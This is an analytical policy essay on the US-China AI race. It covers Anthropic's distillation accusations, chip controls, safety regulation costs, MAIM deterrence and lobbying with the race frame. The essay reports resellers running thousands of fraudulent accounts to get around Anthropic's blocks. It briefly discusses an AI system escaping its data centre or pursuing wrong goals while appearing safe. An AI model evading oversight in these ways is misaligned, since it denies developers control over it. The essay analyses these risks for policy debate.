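DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave it step-by-step examples for training. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic closed them.

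The evidence is much stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples from its own best model in the distillation experiments it published with R1, so 150,000 exchanges with Claude are unlikely to explain much of its success. The exchanges may still have been useful, since DeepSeek used some of them to grade answers during training.

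Anthropic argued that these distillation campaigns strengthened the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. This is only partly right, because Claude's answers come from chips that Anthropic or its suppliers run, and the distiller needs far fewer of its own than it would to train a similar model from scratch. Distillation is better evidence that labs can get around chip controls than that the controls work. But it does support Anthropic's point that fast Chinese progress doesn't prove that chips don't matter.

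Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and to competitors copying its work against its terms. It also argues that a distilled model probably won't keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a distiller copies answers and not the systems that watch for misuse, but Anthropic published no tests of how much protection is lost.

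Protecting weights and stopping distillation would reduce the danger from foreign governments, and from criminals or terrorists who might get a copy without safeguards. Better security could also help a little with loss of control, because defences that keep intruders out of a data centre may also make it harder for an AI system to escape. But a company can lose control of a model that never leaves its servers if the model has learned to pursue the wrong goals and the company gives it important work. Tight security might even make the problem harder to notice by keeping out independent researchers.

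### Whether Anthropic is protecting its business

Most of these policies would hurt Anthropic's competitors, and critics have accused it of promoting them for that reason. The accusations intensified in July 2026, after reports that some Trump administration officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, and that some people accused Anthropic, which hadn't signed, of wanting a ban to protect its commercial position.

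Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website, saying that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. His main fear was still that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI. He argued that a ban on American businesses downloading models wouldn't address this, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would have "serious alignment problems". He said a ban wouldn't help with this either, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

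He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to them, at least for biological weapons, because it was in danger too. He rejected the open letter's claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) said he had subtly undermined the letter while claiming to largely agree with it.

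Mandatory testing is the only one of Amodei's three measures that could directly reveal a model likely to escape its developer's control, and it would apply to Anthropic as well. But he didn't say what should happen to a model that failed.

Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by saying that its policies cost it money. Amodei said the ban on Chinese-owned customers had affected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*. He said he wanted the same restrictions on chips and that this was "not some attempt to manipulate" the chip market. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest".

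The sacrifice seems real, though the figure comes from the company. Turning customers away may also have been partly good business, because some were potential distillers or competitors. If Congress extended the ban to the whole industry, as Chhabra suggested, Anthropic's American rivals would have to give up the same customers. Chip controls could also help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers.

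The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would have removed some of the company's cheapest competition. He published the July post under pressure from critics, but Fortune described his opposition to such bans as long-standing, and he had a commercial reason to say nothing. Anthropic probably believes what it says about China and also benefits from saying it. That benefit doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to check its claims about Chinese copying, which rest mostly on records that only Anthropic can see.

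### What safety rules would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to calculate how much of its lead America would lose by regulating AI for safety. He took it as given that America was in a race with China and assumed that America had ten times as much compute.

The laws he had in mind were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. As he describes them, they would make the largest companies publish their safety policies and the rules they give their models, and would protect whistleblowers. The companies would also have to test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, for example by hacking infrastructure or designing biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

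He estimated the cost of testing from METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work and whose annual budgets he guessed were $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company such as OpenAI. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would be in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and technology to verify where chips are. A 2% increase would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

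The Institute for Progress's estimate that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months makes it possible to turn these costs into time. At that rate, America loses 3.25 months each time its advantage halves. (Alexander's own conversion would make the losses up to about twice as large.)

| Change | American advantage in compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 days |
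| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 weeks |
| Safety rules double training costs | 5 times | 3.25 months |
| America lets China buy far more advanced chips | About 2 times | 7.5 months |

The last row uses a forecast that Alexander cites for one proposal to relax the chip controls. He points out that some of the people who say safety rules would make America lose the race, including Sacks, also supported selling China more chips. If the race were their main concern, they should have worried about the chip sales first. This is a strong reply to those opponents, but it doesn't apply to someone who opposes both safety rules and chip sales.

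The 1% figure is the weakest number in the calculation because it comes from informal conversations. The training cost was also a forecast. If a run cost only $2.5 billion, $25 million of testing would already be 1% of it, and the same tenfold allowance for complexity and delay would make it 10%. Even then, America would lose only two weeks. Alexander also considers a worse case, in which ten rules each add 10%. Together they would double the cost and use up about half of a six- or seven-month lead. His conclusion that the effect is small would therefore still hold if he were wrong by a factor of ten about one set of rules, but not if he were that wrong about every rule.

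A more serious problem is that Alexander counts only the cost of running a safety test, not the delay if a model fails it. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of failing, and failure means the company has to stop for six months to fix the fault. The average delay would be only 18 days, but a company whose model failed would lose nearly the whole American lead. The laws he describes avoid this problem because a company with a worrying result has to report it but doesn't have to stop. They are a light burden partly because they leave the hardest decision, whether to stop, to the company.

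His estimate is therefore a good argument against the claim that modest safety laws would let China win. It doesn't show that America could stay ahead if it took the six months for safety work that Amodei once imagined, or if it barred anyone from releasing a model until they could control it. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. That is true of many of them, but such a treaty raises problems whose effects he doesn't try to estimate.

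He also thinks safety rules might speed America up relative to China. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased weights, and chip-tracking technology would help catch smugglers. American caution might strengthen officials in China who want to be careful. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher ones, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation. The point about smuggling is probably the strongest, because smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute. SB 53's reporting requirement is weaker than it sounds, since a company can report its security practices without having good ones.

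Alexander doesn't defend all regulation of AI. He thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use in factories, schools and weapons, and he worries that Colorado's law on AI discrimination would slow adoption in America by burdening thousands of small organisations. Rules for a few giant developers wouldn't have that effect. Like Alexander, Amodei sought support for safety rules by asking for very little. In September 2025 he called for "a very loose set of requirements" that wouldn't slow innovation.

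### Whether removing rules makes a country safer

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Alexander and argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that removing safety rules would leave a country less secure. He calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from regulation. He says this view depends on three assumptions: a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delays, and being first brings more security than the rushed technology takes away.

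He cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because gaps on a test shrink when the best models approach full marks. The average delay of seven months that Epoch AI found is a better guide, but it still supports his view that leads in AI are short.

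This evidence is awkward for other safety advocates. If no lead lasts, there is little reason to give up safety for one, but there is also no buffer of the kind Amodei wants to use for safety work. Abiri also doubts that chip controls create lasting advantages, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had reduced innovation. An advocate who wants both a long American lead and strict safety rules can use Alexander's argument that rules cost little, but can't comfortably use Abiri's argument that leads don't last.

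Abiri's case that regulation causes little delay relies heavily on examples from other industries. British financial companies that tried out products under a regulator's supervision got approval 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the regulator charge fees. These examples show that clear rules and well-funded regulators work better than vague rules and underfunded ones, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month review would also be longer than America's lead in AI. He is more convincing about China, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

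Finally, Abiri thinks deregulation would make information warfare easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI systems they couldn't control. If a rival gets the same dangerous technology a few months later, both countries have taken those risks for very little. He concedes that taking them might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive. Amodei believes it could be, so their disagreement is about how quickly a better model gives a country power, which Ding and Anthropic also dispute.

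### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They treat superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a matter of national survival, and conclude that no country should rush to build it.

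"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a country that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would attack the project, because it couldn't trust the rival not to dominate it afterwards. It might start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

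The plan combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Competitiveness means that countries would still use AI to strengthen their armies and economies, and America would make more of its own AI chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want America to compete hard below a certain level of danger, but not to seek a monopoly on superintelligence.

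MAIM differs greatly from Amodei's unipolar world because, under MAIM, China would probably attack before America and its allies could make their advantage permanent. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm nonetheless presented the strategy as a way to "ensure U.S. leadership". *Superintelligence Strategy* also describes a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

The threat of sabotage deters a country only if its rivals can see what it is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a country would gain as much from a successful dash for superintelligence as it would lose from a failed one, so it will try whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If its rivals have a 60% chance of noticing and their sabotage works 70% of the time, they stop only 42%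 of attempts, so the country will try. If they notice 90% of the time, they stop 63%, so it won't. In this invented example, better spying does more to deter the country than better weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the strategy by arguing that countries would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. According to the article, the most likely path to such control is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. This argument gives good reason to think countries would want to attack, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice in time, since a company might move gradually from AI that helps its researchers to AI that replaces them, without any change obvious to outsiders.

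MAIM also conflicts with the case for better lab security. If America made its AI companies almost impossible to hack, China would find it harder to steal their models but also harder to sabotage them quietly. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at data centres, which would risk nuclear war. America could try to protect model weights from theft while leaving power supplies open to attack, but it is hard to imagine a president defending that policy.

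Of the three arguments, this one deals most directly with loss of control, because it aims to stop countries from handing AI research over to AI systems, where many researchers expect the greatest danger. Nonproliferation also covers misuse by terrorists. But the threat of sabotage doesn't help developers make AI controllable, and it doesn't stop a dangerous system that rivals fail to notice or don't recognise as a threat until it is running.

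## The objection that the race argument gives up the case for caution

Amodei, Alexander and Hendrycks disagree about a great deal, but each tries to make room for safety within a competition with China. Other people who worry about catastrophic risk think competing is a mistake. They argue that nobody may be able to control the winning system, that China isn't in this race, that a close contest is a good reason to make a deal, and that talk of a race mostly helps people who want no rules.

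### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, responded to Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

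His evidence is that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which may leave the models' underlying goals unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other parts, and he thinks research on controlling such combinations barely counts as a field. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to be able to control the winning system.

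Nobody had a plan in 2024, but someone may still find one. His argument doesn't require loss of control to be close to certain, though. Suppose, using invented values, that a safe American victory is worth 1 to America, a safe Chinese victory 0.2, a loss of control 0, and a world in which nobody builds the system 0.5. If the two countries are equally likely to win and the winner always keeps control, racing is worth 0.6 to America on average. If the chance of losing control is above one in six, that average falls below 0.5, and America should prefer that nobody races.

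The answer changes if China will build the system whatever America does. Staying out is then worth at most 0.2, and the danger of losing control lowers that figure too. If the chance of losing control is 50% either way, racing is worth 0.3 and staying out 0.1. America should stay out only if racing makes the winner's system far more dangerous. For example, if the chance of losing control would be 10% without America in the race, racing would have to raise it above 70%.

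Tegmark's objection is therefore very strong if America could prevent the race, but much weaker if its rival would carry on without it. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing usually claim that China would race anyway. Tegmark believes instead that an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one.

A commenter on his essay thought the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. They suspected that Amodei, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Tegmark replied that even for someone with those beliefs, building AGI without a convincing way to control it would be crazy. He said such a person should want both countries to keep improving AI that they can control and keep deterring each other as they do now.

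Tegmark calls this alternative "tool AI". Each country would let companies sell any AI that met national safety standards, and companies would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety before releasing AGI. He says regulators already ask for such figures elsewhere. A jet engine's failure rate, for example, is below 0.0001% per hour. The rule would cover development as well as sale, as rules on research that could cause a pandemic already do. He expects America and China to adopt these standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

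The comparison with aircraft is less reassuring than Tegmark suggests, because a government gains almost nothing by allowing unsafe engines but might think it could gain a great deal from AGI. He also defines tool AI as AI that people can control, so the plan depends on a test for controllability that nobody has yet devised.

### The three risks of an American race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats loss of control as one of three risks, along with China overtaking America and the race starting a war.

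The risk of being overtaken is the weakest reason not to race, because a country that stays out can fall behind too. America's large advantage in compute also makes being overtaken less likely.

The risk of war is more serious. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of weapons, perhaps even of decisions to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can count missiles but have no good way to measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a likely place for a war to begin.

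TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out an AI race between the US and China. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This is only one moderator's judgement, but it suggests that very tight controls may carry this risk.

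Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. These doubts are also a problem for Hendrycks's plan, which relies on the threat of such an attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating, because the dangers grow with the power at stake. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, rivals have a reason to attack before anyone finishes it. Its makers may not be able to control something so powerful, and if they can, they might use it to overthrow their own democracy.

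Rendall and colleagues reply to the argument that a lead gives America time for safety work. They address Aschenbrenner's version, in which America gets far ahead, "cashes in" part of its lead to do extra alignment work, and then oversees an international safety agreement. He has to assume that China won't attack while it is losing, that America could then frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with acceptable losses, and that the American government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

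That last criticism applies equally to Amodei's six-month buffer. It is harder to answer than the others because it does not depend on any theory about superintelligence or Chinese strategy.

Rendall and colleagues' aims are fairly modest. They doubt that a ban on superintelligence would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build it on ordinary hardware eventually. They put more hope in sharing safety research, which America could start without an agreement. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so America has a similar reason to share alignment methods. The parallel isn't perfect, since a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.

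### Whether China is racing

All this matters less if only one country is trying to win. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier models, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

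*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that AI will eventually let whoever is ahead stay ahead for good. But he considers it a fiction that China is already trying to win such a lead.

Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into as many industries as possible, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 has one cautious phrase on AGI, saying that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer also notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which it would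 probably have to do for a serious national AGI project.

The evidence about compute is the most persuasive. A government can leave its real aims out of a published plan, but it would struggle to hide the transfer of hundreds of thousands of chips to one project. Transformer's comparison of investment is weaker. It sets the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised in total, including its stock market listing, against the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can pay for AI research from their other businesses.

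The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all named AGI as a goal, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. They may not all mean what Americans mean by it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But DeepSeek's models came from a private company, not a government plan, so the AI+ Initiative is a poor guide to what Chinese companies will build next.

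Writers disagree about whether the AI race is real. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Participants in a Brookings discussion hosted by Hass (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, concluded that the word "race" is too simple for two countries with different goals.

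Beijing could also change its mind. If it decided tomorrow that superintelligence would settle the balance of power, its companies would be only months behind the Americans, and the state could direct money and chips to them. So America has some reason to want a lead even though China isn't racing. But it has much less reason to hurry than it would in a race, and more reason to avoid convincing Beijing to start one.

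American policy may already be having that effect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

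AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that even if many people are building AI as fast as they can, going fast may not be in their interest. They may have misjudged their situation. People who say that rivals will never agree to slow down therefore need to show that the incentives reward speed, not just that people are racing. If they are wrong about the incentives, they give up on an agreement that both sides would have preferred.

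### Why a close contest might favour a deal

After R1 came out, Sacks wanted fewer rules and Amodei wanted tighter chip controls. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who used to work at the Center for AI Safety, and Salib teaches law at the University of Houston.

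They begin by doubting that China had caught up. R1 matched o1, but OpenAI had already announced o3, a better model. OpenAI also claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models. They then suppose the two countries are level and ask what each should do.

Their answer starts with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has to run all ten miles. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

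As a rival catches up, the leader's chance of winning falls, so racing has a lower expected value. The outcome also becomes more uncertain, which matters to a country that badly wants to avoid the worst result. Suppose dominating the world is worth 10 to a country, being dominated is worth minus 20, and a truce is worth 0. With a 95% chance of winning, racing is worth 8.5. With a 50% chance, it is worth minus 5. The country should prefer a truce whenever its chance of winning is below two in three.

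Goldstein and Salib then consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that the rewards may grow faster than the lead does. A country whose AI is 5% better might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. Goldstein and Salib accept that a country already well ahead should race harder in this case. But if two countries are level, they argue, a small lead brings little and the other side can match every investment.

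This is the least convincing step in the argument. If large leads bring huge rewards, even a small first lead is valuable because it may grow into a large one. A country that let its rival gain that first lead might never catch up. Evenly matched rivals could easily conclude that they should try hardest while they are still level.

The argument for a truce also depends on being able to enforce one. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that if winning and losing were the only options, each runner should "run like mad". They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, in which the two countries would share control and tax revenue equally. It would have to stay at the frontier so that neither country feared a secret project. They think inspectors could verify this because only the very best systems would need monitoring, and those require conspicuously large amounts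 of compute. They cite New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, as a precedent, but admit that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Such a laboratory would not pause development, and it would have to keep up with private companies. It could lose control of a model as easily as a national laboratory could. It would help safety because two governments with the same models would have less to fear from a delay. But it would be far from existing policy. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes has no Chinese members, and that Washington has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist.

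Goldstein and Salib's reasoning also conflicts with Anthropic's belief that safety talks will go best when America is far ahead, because it implies that a country with a huge lead has the least reason to agree to anything. Both views could be partly right, since a bigger lead probably makes China more willing to make a deal and America less willing. Most estimates put America's lead in 2026 at four to ten months, which is between a tie and a huge lead, so America has some reason to negotiate but is also tempted to keep racing.

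### Who uses the race argument

The best-supported objection concerns lobbying. "When the Chips are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. One co-author summarised it in Transformer, which another co-author edits. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funds the journalism centre where the summary's writer is based. The foundation's concern with catastrophic risk might make its grantees more suspicious of people who oppose AI regulation, but the Transformer article also criticises organisations the foundation has funded, including CSET and RAND.

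The examples begin well before DeepSeek. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors.

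The clearest case involving safety is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It's unclear whether fear of China persuaded him, since opponents also made other arguments.

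A group funded by Meta similarly argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government, and relax copyright limits on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

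Anthropic has also used a version of this argument commercially. Amadori and colleagues cite an investor pitch in which the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction was about rival companies, not China, but it rests on the same idea that an early lead becomes permanent.

None of this shows that the race is imaginary, because a lobbyist can use a true claim. The safety advocates also did not invent the tactic, which Altman and Zuckerberg were using years before Amodei's essays. But the advocates can make it more credible. The claim that safety testing would help China sounds like a reluctant admission when it comes from someone known for fearing AI, whereas people can suspect a company's motives for making it.

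Safety advocates also can't control what others conclude from the race argument. Anthropic says America will win by keeping chips from China, while Nvidia says America will win by "sharing our technologies with the world". The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Yet less than two months later he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned countries not to rush to build superintelligence.

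### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the advocates can answer that Washington was treating AI as a race with China long before DeepSeek, and that anyone who rejected that view would have had no influence. The first claim is well supported. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", as Abiri records.

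Bernie Sanders's experience supports the second part. When he appeared on Capitol Hill in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded lobbying group said that American politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Advocates who hoped to persuade a Republican administration had an obvious reason to avoid such accusations.

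This is a reasonable defence of talking about China, but it has two weaknesses. One is that people close to the safety movement helped make the race frame dominant, so advocates can't treat it as simply a fact of political life. By 2022, according to The Cairo Review, these people's worry about misuse had come to include a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

The other is that Washington had accepted a milder idea than the one Amodei was promoting. *The Manhattan Trap* says that in January 2025 most American politicians wanted to preserve a general technological advantage over China, and that the idea of racing to superintelligence had so far had little effect on policy. An advocate who argued that the first country to build powerful AI might dominate the world was raising the stakes of the rivalry, not just repeating what Washington already believed.

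Using the race argument also didn't ensure that officials listened to the advocates' warnings about AI's dangers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Someone with that view could fully agree with the advocates about beating China and ignore the danger that made them care about AI.

### Conceding the premise or borrowing the language

Caution can seem too dangerous on the premise that China will win if America slows down for safety, and that nothing could be worse. Advocates concede this premise if they agree that America should reject a safety measure because it would shrink the lead, however much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Those who present a measure as a way to compete, but would still support it if it shrank the lead somewhat, are only using the language of the race.

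Whether someone has given up the case for caution therefore depends on whether they would ever accept a smaller lead in exchange for a safer system, not on how often they say "win" or "China." Wanting a lead is not a concession in itself, because a person can want one in order to give some of it up later to make AI safer. Supporting chip controls isn't a concession either, since the controls don't require America to be any less cautious.

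| Position | Does it accept a smaller lead for safety? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| America should slow down now, by less than its lead | Yes | Borrows the language |
| Safety rules are fine because they cost almost nothing | It doesn't say | Undecided until a costly measure comes up |
| America can slow down once its lead reaches a stated size | Yes, when that condition is met | Concedes for now |
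| America can slow down once its lead is big enough, with no size given | Not at any point that others can check | Concedes in practice |
| Safety rules are acceptable only if they don't slow America down | No | Concedes |

The last row describes Altman's position at the May 2025 hearing, where he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Amodei's statement that his opponents' argument about China was "absolutely correct" belongs one row higher, because he had in mind slowing down later but didn't say how large a lead that would require.

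An advocate can also concede the premise by leaving out loss of control. Amadori and colleagues separate people who expect superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power from people who expect it to escape control and perhaps destroy humanity. The two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. Coming first is worth almost any sacrifice if they can, but worth nothing if they can't.

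Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many people are somewhere in between. Amodei is one of them, since he takes loss of control seriously and still wants democracies to build powerful AI first. But a reader who sees only an argument like his January 2025 essay, which doesn't mention that danger, will naturally assume that the winner keeps control of the AI. An advocate's public requests matter more than their private fears when judging political influence, because officials could act only on what they heard.

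## What the argument won in Washington, 2025 to 2026

Safety advocates who argued from competition with China could defend doing so by the results. If the argument kept officials listening, Washington would probably have adopted some of their requests, including measures against catastrophic risk. The table compares their main requests with what had happened by early December 2026.

| What advocates asked for | What followed | Who used the China argument |
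|---|---|---|
| A ban on H20 sales (January 2025) | A ban in April 2025, lifted in July | Both sides |
| Well-enforced chip controls (January 2025) | No enforcement of the diffusion rule from May 2025; a new rule on rented chips in November 2026 | Both sides |
| Government testing of AI models (March 2025) | A voluntary scheme in June 2026 | Mostly opponents |
| State transparency laws (2025 and 2026) | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly opponents |
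| A federal transparency standard (2025) | A House bill, not yet law | Both sides |
| No H200 sales (January 2026) | Licences for about 880,000 H200s and similar chips | Both sides |
| Federal action against distillation (February 2026) | A White House memo in April 2026 | Supporters |
| The OVERWATCH and MATCH bills on chips and chipmaking equipment (June 2026) | Agreement to put both in the annual defence bill, not yet law | Both sides |
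| Mandatory testing, with power to block unsafe models (June 2026) | No such law | Mostly opponents |

### The chip decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, as Amodei had wanted, but in July it allowed them again. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) treats the April decision as a good start that the administration didn't follow through on. Feith works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and wants strict controls.

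Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May without a replacement. According to Feith, this seems to have accidentally opened a gap. Biden's officials had folded the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into the new rule, so those restrictions apparently lapsed with it. A company in China still couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could. The Commerce Department did not say that such sales need a licence until 31 May 2026. Trump had repeatedly said that no Blackwells should go to Chinese buyers, so for about a year the rules appear to have been looser than his stated policy.

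Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to tighten curbs on chip sales to China with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia could sell them there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill with White House support, and that Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

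### How Nvidia and Sacks argued for selling chips

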